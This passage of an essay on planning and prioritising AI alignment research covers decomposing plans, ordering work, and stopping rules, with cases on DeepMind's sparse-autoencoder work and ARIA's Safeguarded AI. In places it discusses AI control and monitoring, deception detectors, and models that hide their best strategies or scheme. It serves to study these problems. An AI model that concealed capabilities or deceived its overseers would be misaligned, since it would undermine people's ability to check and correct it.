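| The parts all succeed or all fail together | 80% |
| A second, independent ten-part plan runs alongside the first | 20% |
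| Each part has two independent methods, and either will do | 66% |

The last two plans both involve twenty pieces of work, but a second method for each part helps far more because one failure no longer ruins a whole plan. This works only if each method for a part produces what the next part needs.

A plan that needs all its parts is more likely to work if the parts tend to succeed together, but alternatives are less useful if they tend to fail together. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's director estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. The director expects similar methods to break down together because many share assumptions, such as that people can recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. ARC's approach might survive that failure, which makes it more valuable as a backup than its 10% chance of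 success suggests. The expected benefit is still small in absolute terms, and the director gives the example of overall risk falling from 20% to 19.6%.

Rough probabilities can show when a bottleneck deserves priority. Suppose five plans all need a theory of abstraction, which has a 20% chance of arriving in time, and each plan would then have an independent 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one plan works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.7⁵), or about 17%. Adding a sixth plan of the same kind raises this to only 18%, while doubling the chance of the theory raises it to 33%. Adding a plan that doesn't need the theory would raise it from 17% to 25%, even if that plan had only a 10% chance of working. So a funder who thinks several plans depend on the same result should usually fund at least one plan that doesn't.

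People can misuse this arithmetic to make almost any plan look hopeless. If someone splits a part with a 90% chance of success into three pieces and gives each piece 90%, the part's chance falls to 73%, although the work hasn't changed. The three chances should multiply to 90%, so each needs to be about 97%. The assessor should also estimate each part's chance assuming the earlier parts have succeeded, because those successes are often evidence about the next part.

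### Checking a finished decomposition

A simple check is to assume that every part has succeeded and then try to write out why the goal follows. In the notation that Buhl and colleagues use, a writer who divides a claim into subclaims that don't logically imply it must add a "side-claim" explaining why the subclaims are enough. In their scenario, a second copy of the system advises staff, so the sketch needs a separate claim that using the two copies together adds no new risk.

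Natural abstraction has a gap, because researchers who could read every concept in an AI system would still have to make the system pursue one of them. A reader of Wentworth's update doubted that minds store a goal in one place. The reader's example was a person living alone on an island whose mind is edited so that he spends fifty years on one problem in number theory. Sooner or later he would ask himself why he was doing it, and he couldn't do good mathematics without the ability to ask such questions. Another reader replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't hold, so the machinery for planning may be easier to redirect than the example suggests. Neither disputed that making a system pursue a concept is a separate step from understanding its concepts.

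Winer gives an example of how studying parts separately can miss a property of the whole. Examining a network one neuron at a time can't show that the network is honest, because deception would come from how the neurons work together, not from any single neuron. He wants parts that are simple and also unable to "conspire". Assurance engineers have the same worry about separate safety cases for separate stages of development.

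Another check is whether someone is responsible for each interface, the point where one part's result becomes another part's input. Suppose theorists prove that debate keeps errors below 1% as long as neither debater could gain more than 0.1% by changing strategy, but engineers can only get that gain down to 1%. The company then has no safety argument, even though both teams have done good work. Someone has to be responsible for that number and tell both teams early that their figures don't match. A programme that divides its work into technical areas, as Safeguarded AI did, needs someone to do this at every boundary between areas. For ARC, the interface is the format of an explanation, since its estimators have to be able to use whatever it extracts from training.

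Finally, an assessor should check whether one part contains the whole original difficulty. "Collect feedback, train the model, and make sure it has good goals" has three parts, but the last is essentially the original problem. Exploration guarantees are suspect for this reason, since a model that hides its best strategies is close to the deceptive model that alignment researchers already feared. Buhl and colleagues answer that they have made the problem smaller, because they no longer have to define scheming and only have to show that a model isn't giving up reward on a clearly defined task. That seems a real gain, though it depends on the judges' rewards being accurate.

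ARC's agenda has more than one such part. It also requires a precise statement of what behaviour to reward, which Winer calls its most neglected ingredient, and he can't yet explain how mechanistic anomaly detection would work. Breaking an agenda into parts is still useful when one part is hard, because people can at least see where to send their best researchers. But estimates of the whole plan's chances should account for the hard part. If nine parts are 99% likely to succeed and the tenth is 5% likely, the plan has a 4.6% chance, and reporting that nine-tenths of the parts are nearly certain would badly mislead a funder.

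## Choosing what to do first and when to stop

The order of work matters a great deal when nine parts of a plan are 99% likely to succeed and one is 5% likely. Suppose each part takes a year and the team gives up at the first failure. The team will work for an average of 9.6 years if it leaves the hard part until last, usually to find that the plan has failed, and 1.4 years if it starts with the hard part. The chance of success is the same either way, but a team that starts with the hard part usually has years left to try something else.

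### The ordering rule

In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends starting with the part of a project that is most informative per unit of time. He used to start with whatever he already knew how to do, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan, including the parts he had finished. He made little progress for over a year before he switched to this order, and afterwards completed a project every four months on average, though he acknowledges that other changes helped.

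The hardest part of a project isn't always the most informative. A long calculation may be difficult but very likely to work, because the researcher has done many like it. If the project also depends on a quick step that is unfamiliar to her, it makes sense to try that first, since its failure would save her from doing the calculation.

To turn this into a rule, suppose all the parts must succeed, their chances are independent, and the researcher finds out whether a part has failed only when she finishes it. Part i takes time tᵢ and succeeds with probability pᵢ. If she does part i and then part j, she always spends tᵢ but spends tⱼ only if part i succeeds. Part i should therefore come first when

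tᵢ + pᵢtⱼ < tⱼ + pⱼtᵢ

which rearranges to

(1 − pᵢ) ÷ tᵢ > (1 − pⱼ) ÷ tⱼ

The other parts don't affect this comparison, because swapping two neighbours changes neither the chance of reaching them nor the chance of getting past both. She can keep swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order until all the parts are sorted by (1 − p) ÷ t, largest first. She doesn't need to compare every possible order, which Steinhardt thought would make finding the best one intractable with more than two parts.

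Take a project with three parts:

| Part | Time | Chance of success | (1 − p) ÷ t |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month | 50% | 0.50 |
| B | 6 months | 90% | 0.017 |
| C | 3 months | 60% | 0.13 |

The best order is A, C, B. The researcher always spends a month on A, has a 50% chance of spending three months on C, and has a 30% chance of spending six months on B. This takes 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.3 months on average. The order B, C, A, which starts with the safest part, takes 6 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.54 × 1 = 9.24 months on average. The chance that all three parts succeed is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 27% in either order.

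The time saved matters most to someone who can move on to another project. If she starts a similar project each time one ends, she will succeed about once every 16 months with the best order (4.3 ÷ 0.27) and about once every 34 months with the worst.

Steinhardt's preferred version assumes that a failure can appear at any time during the work, and it sorts tasks by their failure rate, −ln(p) ÷ t. The two versions can produce different orders. In his example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. The easy task should come first if failures appear only at the end, but the hard task should come first if they can appear at any time, because it would often fail long before the four hours were up. For A, B and C, both versions give the same order.

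If only one of the parts needs to work, the researcher should sort by p ÷ t instead. She now wants to succeed as soon as possible, so she starts with the part that has the highest chance of working per month spent on it.

### Cheap tests before expensive work

A researcher can often learn whether a part will fail without finishing it. Suppose a two-week pilot would expose three quarters of the ways C could fail and would never indicate failure when C would work. The pilot has a 30% chance of ending the project in half a month, which gives it a score of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The pilot should therefore come before A, but the rest of C should still come after A. The average time falls from 4.3 months to 4.05, including the time spent on the pilot.

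Steinhardt calls this "de-risking", and he recommends doing it for every part before completing any of them. If a dataset is slow to prepare, a researcher can first download a few thousand examples and read some of them. If a component is hard to build, she can substitute a version that cheats, such as one that looks up the right answers, to see how well the complete system could possibly work. In a study of debate, for example, she could replace the human judge with a program that always picks the correct side. If training still went wrong, better judges alone wouldn't fix it.

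Theorists can do something similar by looking for counterexamples. One counterexample to an intermediate claim rules out every proof that relies on that claim, which may save months of trying to prove it in different ways.

### When the rule gives the wrong order

The rule assumes that a result on one part doesn't change the chances of the others. Suppose A and C depend on the same doubtful idea, so that success on A would raise C's chance from 60% to 96%. If A succeeded, C's score would fall from 0.13 to 0.013, below B's, so the researcher should do B next. She should recalculate the scores after each result. A part can also be worth doing early because it gives information about something else, as the measurements for the unsuccessful uranium hydride bomb did for the plutonium gun.

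Some parts are valuable even if the project fails. Suppose B is a public set of tests that other laboratories would use. The team has a 90% chance of producing it if they start with B, but only a 27% chance if they follow the order A, C, B. A team that cares about the tests may reasonably accept the longer average time that comes with starting with B.

The rule also leaves out what a researcher learns for later projects. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of structural-biology laboratories, used simulations to estimate that the laboratories' output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not explored. However, those laboratories could compare many similar projects, which someone with a single large agenda can't do.

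Wrong estimates of p often do less damage than one might expect. A should come before C unless A's real chance of success is above 87%, and C should come before B unless C's is above 95%. Steinhardt admits that his own numbers are made up, and he uses broad categories for the chance of success. Near-certainty about a favourite idea is more dangerous. If a founder favoured C and gave it a 97% chance, she would leave it until last, and the average time would rise to 5.35 months.

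It can also be unclear when a part has failed, since a proof that hasn't worked after three months might work after four. The values of p and t make sense only together, as the chance of success by a certain date, so a researcher has to decide when she would give up before she can properly use the rule.

### Turning a part into a task

To make a part into a task, a team needs a small test case, a baseline to beat, a measure, a date and a stopping rule. A team could do this for the test that freezes an AI debater and trains its opponent further to see whether the debater is holding back:

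- For the test case, the team trains forty small debating models, twenty of which hold back a strong argument.
- The baseline is a simpler check that looks only at whether a model's scores have stopped improving.
- The measure is how many of the twenty models the method catches, with at most two false alarms among the others.
- The team sets a date six weeks away.
- The team continues to larger models if the method catches at least 14 of the twenty and beats the baseline. Otherwise it stops, unless it finds a specific fault in the experiment, in which case it gets one extension of two weeks.

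The number of models matters because a good method can fail a small test by chance. If each model is an independent trial, a method that catches 80% of such models in the long run has a 91% chance of catching at least 14 of twenty, while one that catches half has a 6% chance. With only five models and a pass mark of four, those chances would be 74% and 19%, so the team would abandon the good method about a quarter of the time.

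Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and to develop new ones only when those fail. Starting with a simple baseline keeps a team from taking credit for solving an easy problem. Nanda's team also limits its exploration. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. A researcher who wants to continue without a test of their idea should extend the work only once, for a fixed period, ideally after talking to someone outside the project.

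Two weeks would be too short for some good research. A project that Jack Lindsey supervised started from the vague question of what an AI model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two before they found a pattern of activity that seemed to correspond to it, and this led to measurable tasks. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser limits because it has good judgement and early access to new models, which often contain something interesting. Nanda's team also accepts longer periods for work such as designing new architectures, and suggests checking progress after two weeks and deliberately deciding whether to continue.

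### The Heilmeier questions

George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote a set of questions for deciding which research programmes were worth their risk. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight. According to The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?*, many agencies modelled on DARPA have used them to select programmes. The table applies the questions to long-horizon research.

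| Question | Problem it can expose | Difficulty in basic research |
|---|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in words without jargon? | The agenda is only an ambition. | Theorists may need a new concept before they can state the goal. |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | The team hasn't looked for a simpler method. | Nobody yet aligns superhuman systems, so there is no current practice. |
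| What is new, and why should it succeed? | The approach has already failed elsewhere. | The honest reason may be only a promising analogy. |
| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | Nobody would use the result. | The uses of a discovery may appear decades later. |
| What are the risks? | The team hasn't identified the part most likely to fail. | The worst obstacle may be one that nobody has thought of. |
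| How much will it cost? | The budget covers only the easy parts. | Nobody may know the cost to within a factor of ten. |
| How long will it take? | The result would arrive too late. | The necessary ideas may not come on schedule. |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | No result would count as failure. | The team may choose an exam that it expects to pass. |

The final question is the most useful one for an agenda with no stopping rule, such as MIRI's agent foundations. It helps more when combined with the ordering rule. A team's mid-term exam should cover the part with the largest (1 − p) ÷ t, since passing an exam on the safe parts would be little evidence that the team should continue.

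ARPA-H (2024), an American health research agency, added a question about how a programme will address cost, accessibility and user experience so that everyone can benefit. Safety researchers could similarly ask whether developers would adopt their method.

A funder should be careful about rejecting basic research because the researcher's answers are vague. Someone studying how networks form concepts may have no sensible estimate of the total cost, but she can still say what she will try in the next three months and what would change her mind. The questions are much more useful when asked about that smaller piece of work.

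### Technology readiness levels

NASA developed technology readiness levels to judge whether a technology was mature enough for a space mission. The scale now has nine levels. Applied to a detector for deception in AI systems, it might look like this:

| Levels | General meaning | The deception detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Someone observes a principle and proposes a use for it. | Researchers notice that lying leaves a trace in a model's internal activity. |
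| 3–4 | The idea works in a laboratory, first in part and then as a combined system. | The detector catches lies that researchers planted in a small model. |
| 5–6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions. | It catches lies in a current full-size model doing ordinary tasks. |
| 7–8 | A prototype works in its real setting, and the finished version passes its checks. | A company runs it on live conversations. |
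| 9 | The technology has succeeded in actual use. | It has caught real deception during normal operation. |

The scale is good at showing the gap between a laboratory result and a usable tool. A team at level 4 can't honestly call its detector ready for release, and a funder can see that the next expense should be a more realistic test.

The scale is much less informative about early research. Almost all of agent foundations and natural abstraction would sit at level 1 or 2, so years of real progress might not change the score. A high level also doesn't indicate how likely the work is to reach the next one. And the scale assumes that people can reproduce the conditions in which they will use the technology, which safety researchers can't yet do for systems far more capable than today's.

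A method can also become less ready, as the plutonium gun did when the reactor samples arrived. A detector that works on one model may drop back to level 4 when a company releases the next one, so its level should always come with the model's name and the test date.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Nanda's team made one of the field's best-documented stopping decisions in March 2025, when it reduced its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). While a language model reads a text, its activity at any point is a long list of numbers, x. An SAE is a simpler network that learns to rebuild this list from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₘ:

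x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The numbers z₁ to zₘ, called latents, measure how strongly each direction is present. Researchers train the SAE to rebuild x accurately while keeping almost all the latents at zero. They hoped each latent would correspond to one concept, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against, so the team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and the number of active latents. It later said it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could describe any activity in an interpretable way. It could reduce the reconstruction error, but it didn't know what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be.

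Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who were on the team, then tried a different kind of test. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with something as hard as finding deception, they should already make some useful task easier. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts because they could score it objectively, other people cared about it, and they thought SAEs might have an advantage.

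The experiment used the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for checking and 3,850 of different kinds for a harder test. Some harmful prompts included a "jailbreak", text that tricks a model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The harder test used jailbreaks and disguises not found in the training prompts, so a classifier that had learned only the style of the training examples would do badly.

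Their baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. The SAE classifiers did the same with only a few latents. The researchers expected a linear probe to do better on familiar prompts but thought a handful of clean concepts would generalize better to new prompts.

They scored the linear probe by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

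| Classifier | Training prompts | New kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activity | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Much worse, and unable to fit the examples | Worse than the linear probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activity | About 0.001 lower than the linear probe on the original | 0.048 lower |

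The researchers suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they continued the training on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. The loss from using the rebuilt activity fell from 0.048 to 0.039, so the SAEs were still discarding information the classifier needed.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data, a benefit the team hadn't planned to measure. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they corrected the data. This made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe also benefited from the correction.

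Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but keep using them as a tool. They planned to study how models differ from one another, models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before they answer. They said their own result wasn't enough to justify the change. Other groups' negative results on classifying text, removing knowledge from a model and steering its behaviour also influenced them, as did the lack of convincing successes. They said they might return to fundamental SAE research if somebody solved some of the core problems or found an especially important and tractable direction.

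### Whether the test was fair

A reader of the post objected that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined. An SAE's latents contain less information than the original activity, which puts the SAE classifier at a disadvantage. The SAE may also have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the dataset. The reader suggested predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it would refuse a request. Smith and colleagues had themselves become unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of prompts.

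In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) extend this objection to the other negative results, in all of which researchers used SAEs to detect, remove or increase a known concept. They argue that SAEs are better at finding concepts nobody specified, such as the features of a headline that predict how many people will click on it.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that SAEs are a major advance, and that each test has a 60% chance of a positive result if they are and a 10% chance if they aren't. One negative result should lower the person's estimate from 30% to 16%, and three independent ones should lower it to about 4%. But if all three tests share the flaw that Peng and colleagues describe, the second and third add little evidence, and the estimate should stay much closer to 16%.

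*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or many wrong labels, and found that simple baselines could match or beat SAEs. The study was not fully independent of the DeepMind team's work, because its co-authors Rajamanoharan and Nanda were also members of that team. It also left open whether SAEs help with other tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers call it reasonable to continue with a more ambitious version of SAEs if someone has a promising direction.

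Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied to Smith and colleagues that exhaustive understanding had never been his reason for using SAEs. He valued them as an approximate tool for cases where people can't collect data that isolates the behaviour they are worried about. One of his experiments used SAEs to stop a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. He conceded that a simple method of deleting words also worked well there, which weakened the evidence.

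### What later work found

The original test didn't support the decision, but two studies from 2026 do. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed some components at random values or kept them close to a random starting point. If the standard tests measured whether an SAE had learned real concepts, the restricted versions should have done far worse. The restricted versions scored 0.69 against the ordinary SAEs' 0.72 on classifying text with a few latents, 0.87 against 0.90 on how easily another AI system could describe the latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to a model's knowledge.

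The restricted SAEs could still learn with their other components, so the scores don't mean that trained SAEs contain only noise. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. With a realistic mix of common and rare features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can reconstruct activity fairly well using the wrong concepts, which is a serious problem for researchers who used reconstruction error to guide their work.

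In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that two of the standard measures could get worse as an SAE received more training. The most reliable measure used the same 113 datasets as Kantamneni and colleagues, and its score varied by only about 0.2% when Chanin repeated it on the same SAE. But even this measure did not reliably distinguish slightly different versions of one design. On several other measures, the version that scored best changed with the random starting point of the training run. Some of the field's small improvements may therefore have been due to chance.

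The team's view had changed little by December 2025. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes SAEs as powerful for discovering unexpected things, such as a model's internal representation of whether it can recall facts about a person. When researchers already know what they are looking for, it recommends building a dataset instead. That month the team also released new SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presents them as a way to speed up safety research, and its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority.

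Some researchers still think the field went too far in rejecting SAEs, including agarriga, who reports in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* meeting people who say that SAEs don't work. The evidence supports this view fairly well. DeepMind had good reason to stop refining SAEs against measures it couldn't interpret, but one classification task couldn't show that SAEs were useless, and Smith and colleagues did not claim that it had.

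The team could have made the decision clearer by setting a threshold beforehand. Smith and colleagues had said that an SAE would look promising if it merely came close to the baseline while working in a different way. With five or more latents, the SAE classifiers closed most of the gap. Someone who liked SAEs could have called that a success, because nobody had said how close they had to come. The test also took little work compared with a year of improving SAEs, so by the ordering rule it should have come much earlier.

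### Stopping too soon and too late

A team may be stopping too soon if:

- The method would probably have failed the test even if the idea behind it were right.
- The team tried only one version of the idea. Steinhardt warns against concluding that an approach doesn't work after trying perhaps 0.1% of the ways to carry it out.
- Nobody can explain the failure, or the only reason for stopping is that people have lost enthusiasm.
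- Several negative results seem to agree but share the same data, assumptions or researchers.
- The simpler method won on a task that the new method was never meant for.

Before stopping, the team can ask a supporter of the idea to design one more test and predict its result. The team should also decide exactly what it is giving up. A failed experiment may rule out one version of a method without ruling out the general approach. A funder can also end part of a programme but keep the programme's goal, as ARIA did when it cancelled funding calls in Safeguarded AI.

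The signs of a missed stop are different:

- The team redefines its goal after each failure, so that the latest result always counts as progress.
- It keeps improving a score without being able to say what a better score would allow anyone to do.
- It has extended the deadline more than once.
- Different attempts keep failing for the same reason. Steinhardt once spent months on approaches that shared a flaw, although he had enough data to see it within a couple of weeks.
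- A simpler method already does the job, and the team has stopped comparing its own method with it.

A team can legitimately change its goal, since researchers often learn that their first question was wrong. It should then record the old goal as a failure and write down a new measure, date and stopping rule before running the next experiment. For example, if SAE researchers now say that the real purpose is to discover unknown concepts, they could hide ten unusual behaviours in a model and give one group SAEs and another group simpler tools. They should decide in advance how many more behaviours the SAE group must find to justify the extra resources SAEs require.

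## A worked case, the Safeguarded AI programme from 2022 to 2026

In November 2025, ARIA stopped a planned £18 million award within its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. By May 2026, it had given the programme a new goal. The original goal came from a plan that David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, had published three years earlier.

### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple proposed the Open Agency Architecture in December 2022. Its goal was an AI system that would help people end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build an AI that causes a global catastrophe, without posing a greater danger itself. The system didn't need to capture human values in full. It was meant to prevent disaster while researchers worked on more ambitious kinds of alignment.

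In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad separates three jobs: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. AI "modellers" would translate scientific knowledge into a formal model of the world, making small changes that people could review like computer code. "Elicitors" would help representatives of different groups express their wishes in the same formal language. Some elicitors would look for outcomes that satisfied the written wishes but that people would hate.

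A training process would then search for a policy that did well in the model, while a verified simulator looked for ways the policy could fail. A bargaining program would choose a compromise between the groups, and people would review it before deployment. The deployed system would delegate detailed work to narrow policies with short time limits.

Nobody could give exact probabilities for everything in such a model, so the plan used ranges. If experts could say only that the chance of a flood was between 1% and 5%, a policy would have to be safe for every value in that range. The world model would be a set of possible models, and people hoped one of them would be close to reality.

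The plan rests on four hypotheses:

- Scientific sufficiency: people can build a world model that is accurate enough for the task and that human experts understand.
- Deontic sufficiency: there is a list of features that people can understand and that would make human survival very likely if a policy respected all of them.
- Model-checking feasibility: software can prove limits on how a trained policy behaves in the model, and can do so soon enough for a sufficiently powerful coalition to gain by switching to this method.
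- Time-bounded optimisation: developers can train capable policies that work within a time limit and don't lock in their own control.

davidad claimed that if any of these hypotheses failed, people could detect the failure before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model checking, since without a proof nobody would deploy the system. It is less convincing for scientific sufficiency. If the model left out a way for the policy to cause harm, the proof could still succeed, and people would have to notice the omission by other means.

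He told one reader that even he gave the plan only about a 30% chance of working in time. If the four hypotheses were independent and equally likely, each would need about a 74% chance of being true to give that overall chance. He also said the plan was more a research agenda with a story about how to combine the results than something engineers already knew how to build.

Another reader suggested testing the central idea in a toy example. The ranges of uncertainty had to be wide enough to expose a scheming system but narrow enough to let useful policies pass. If that was possible for the whole world, it should be possible in a toy example too. The reader reported that davidad seemed to agree and said such an example was on his list of things to demonstrate.

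### The 2023 roadmaps

Few people could follow the original proposal, so in April 2023 Kolly and Segerie published a longer explanation, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, based on discussions with the proposal's author. They illustrated deontic sufficiency with an example about hearing. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect a listener's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Similarly, the AI system might avoid catastrophe by respecting a few boundaries, without understanding everything people value.

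Kolly and Segerie expected the world model to be one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, though davidad thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Leading AI companies might have to stop building larger models for a year or more during the work. The AI systems building the world model would also need to be close to AGI, so the plan couldn't start in earnest until little time was left. As far as they knew, nobody had ever run a simulation with the proposed kind of uncertainty, and one expert said that only three people fully understood the theory behind it. Verification methods could handle networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, but for policies that make a series of decisions, they still worked only in simple environments.

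Their roadmap had four stages:

1. Researchers would build small prototypes in the third quarter of 2023.
2. AI companies would start their own projects by the end of that year.
3. The companies would formally commit to investing more in the plan in late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028.
4. An international consortium would be building the system by 2029.

Several of the proposed first projects were actionable. In one, a researcher would record the choices that hand-written rules make while a model checker searches for a proof. She would train a language model to imitate those choices, use it in place of the rules, and then reward it for finding proofs. A bad choice would slow the checker down but could never make it accept a false proof, so she could safely use an unreliable model. Another project was a toy version of the video game Super Mario that used the new kind of uncertainty.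 A suggestion near the end of the long list was to use parts of the plan to produce formally verified software on a larger scale, which is roughly what ARIA now funds.

In May 2023, *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, by Turan, Collins and colleagues, split the early work into nine subprojects and proposed uses that didn't need advanced AI, such as dividing a town's budget or allocating energy. In the budget example, a possible decision is any way of giving each proposal i in a set X an amount f(i) of zero or more, as long as the total is no more than the budget b. A language model could translate a plain description of a decision into this form.

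The subproject on bargaining shows how the last step might work. Suppose one resident cares only about a park and another only about a library, and a project with a share s of the budget delivers √s of its full benefit. If they tossed a coin to decide who controlled the whole budget, each would get half the full benefit on average. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains over the coin toss:

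(√s − 0.5) × (√(1 − s) − 0.5)

The best choice is s = 0.5, an equal split, which gives each of them about 71% of the full benefit.

This small version was useful for testing the bargaining, but it did not test most of the doubtful hypotheses. Its simplest world model was a set of written predictions from a group of experts, and it excluded most work on model checking and simulation. A town could adopt the method successfully without anyone learning whether a formal world model could support a safety proof.

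Later reviews of the bold plan focused on the missing prototypes. One reviewer thought it very implausible that anyone could build a provably safe robot factory this way, and suspected that small prototypes would fail too, which was a reason to build them sooner. One of the explanation's two authors made a similar complaint about the Super Mario project, saying that somebody should have finished it by then if it was simple, and that people needed to know if it wasn't. A reader who had studied the underlying theory for half a year could not work out what the project was supposed to be. Under the ordering rule, a short experiment that might well expose a fatal flaw should have come near the beginning.

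### From a plan to a £59 million programme

ARIA funded Dalrymple to pursue the idea as a programme director. ARIA said it wanted safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), replaced the single model of the world with models for particular uses, which people could later combine.

The thesis centres on a "gatekeeper", a workflow that uses advanced AI to produce safe systems. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the setting and define what counts as safe. Another AI searches for a proof that a system meets the definition, and a training process adapts that system to make it easier to verify. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and people deploy the system only if the proof passes.

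Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to refute a claim that a sceptic might make.

| Technical area | Sceptic's claim | What the team would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | Nobody can formally define safety in the real world. | Experts who aren't mathematicians can write models and specifications, and software can check proofs about them. |
| 2. Machine learning | A provably safe system couldn't compete economically. | In simulation, a trained controller with a proven safety limit beats unverified ones on performance and resilience. |
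| 3. Applications | Nobody would use such a system. | An organisation runs one in practice. |

He thought success in any one of the three areas would make the programme valuable, and success in all three would reveal a practical path to safe, transformative AI.

ARIA planned to fund the mathematical theory first and expected researchers to change problems every few months if necessary. Applications originally came last, but Dalrymple moved their preparatory phase to second after people warned that the tools might not suit anyone's needs. Teams would meet at quarterly workshops to agree on the format of anything they had to pass to each other.

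The £18 million for machine learning would go to one non-profit organisation with strong security. The machine-learning work would be secret by default, because a reliable method for making AI meet any specification could also help someone who wrote a harmful one. The scaffolding would be open source. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

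For applications, Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understood in principle and could predict reasonably well, such as balancing an electricity grid. The problems also had to come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to currently impractical. A team could then start small and see how far its method scaled, as reviewers of the earlier plan had wanted.

The most ambitious part of the theory of change depended on politics. Governments and companies would have to believe that they could restrict their use of advanced AI to verified systems, that such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI, that this would take less than 15 years, and that they would still get more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. In Dalrymple's simplified model of their incentives, cooperation could then be stable because no one would gain by abandoning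 the agreement.

### A proof about a water tank

A simple invented example shows how a world model, a specification and a proof certificate fit together. A neural network controls the drain of a storage tank 10 metres deep. Each minute, rain raises the water level by at most 0.3 metres, and the network can lower it by at most 0.4 metres.

The world model describes how the water level changes:

next level = x + w − u

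Here x is the current water level, w is the rain (anywhere from 0 to 0.3) and u is the amount the network drains. The specification is that if the water level starts at 8 metres or less, it never rises above 10.

The proof certificate can be a single number, here a water level of 9.5 metres. The checker confirms that the water starts below 9.5 metres, that 9.5 metres is below the top of the tank, and that if the water is at or below 9.5 metres now, it will still be at or below 9.5 metres a minute later, for any rainfall the model allows. Together these facts prove that the tank never overflows.

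Confirming the last fact takes most of the work. In the heaviest rain the next level is x + 0.3 − u, so the network must drain at least x − 9.2 metres. This matters only when x is between 9.2 and 9.5, since below 9.2 even a closed drain is safe for a minute. The checker therefore has to bound the network's output across that whole interval, not just at a few test points. An untrusted AI can search for the number 9.5, because a wrong number would fail the check.

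The thesis also requires limits on probability. Suppose the drain has at most a one in ten million chance of jamming each minute. The chance that it jams during a day of 1,440 minutes is then at most 0.0144%. Dalrymple's example specification requires the chance of harm to be below 0.01%, so this limit is too loose to prove that the tank meets the specification. The team would need a more reliable drain or a better argument.

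In his example, someone counts as harmed only if they would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing, so the result depends on what "nothing" means. If it means leaving the drain shut, steady rain would flood the neighbours anyway, so a flood the network allowed through inaction wouldn't count as harm.

In a storm that adds 0.5 metres a minute, more than the world model allows, the proof remains valid but the tank overflows. Dalrymple's partial answer was to monitor the system while it runs and raise an alarm when the data stops matching the model.

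He also described a way to use a network that nobody can verify. A small program approves each action only if a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe afterwards, and otherwise the backup takes over. For the tank, the backup opens the drain fully. That removes 0.4 metres of water a minute, so the level can't rise as long as rainfall stays within the model's limit.

### seL4 and HACMS

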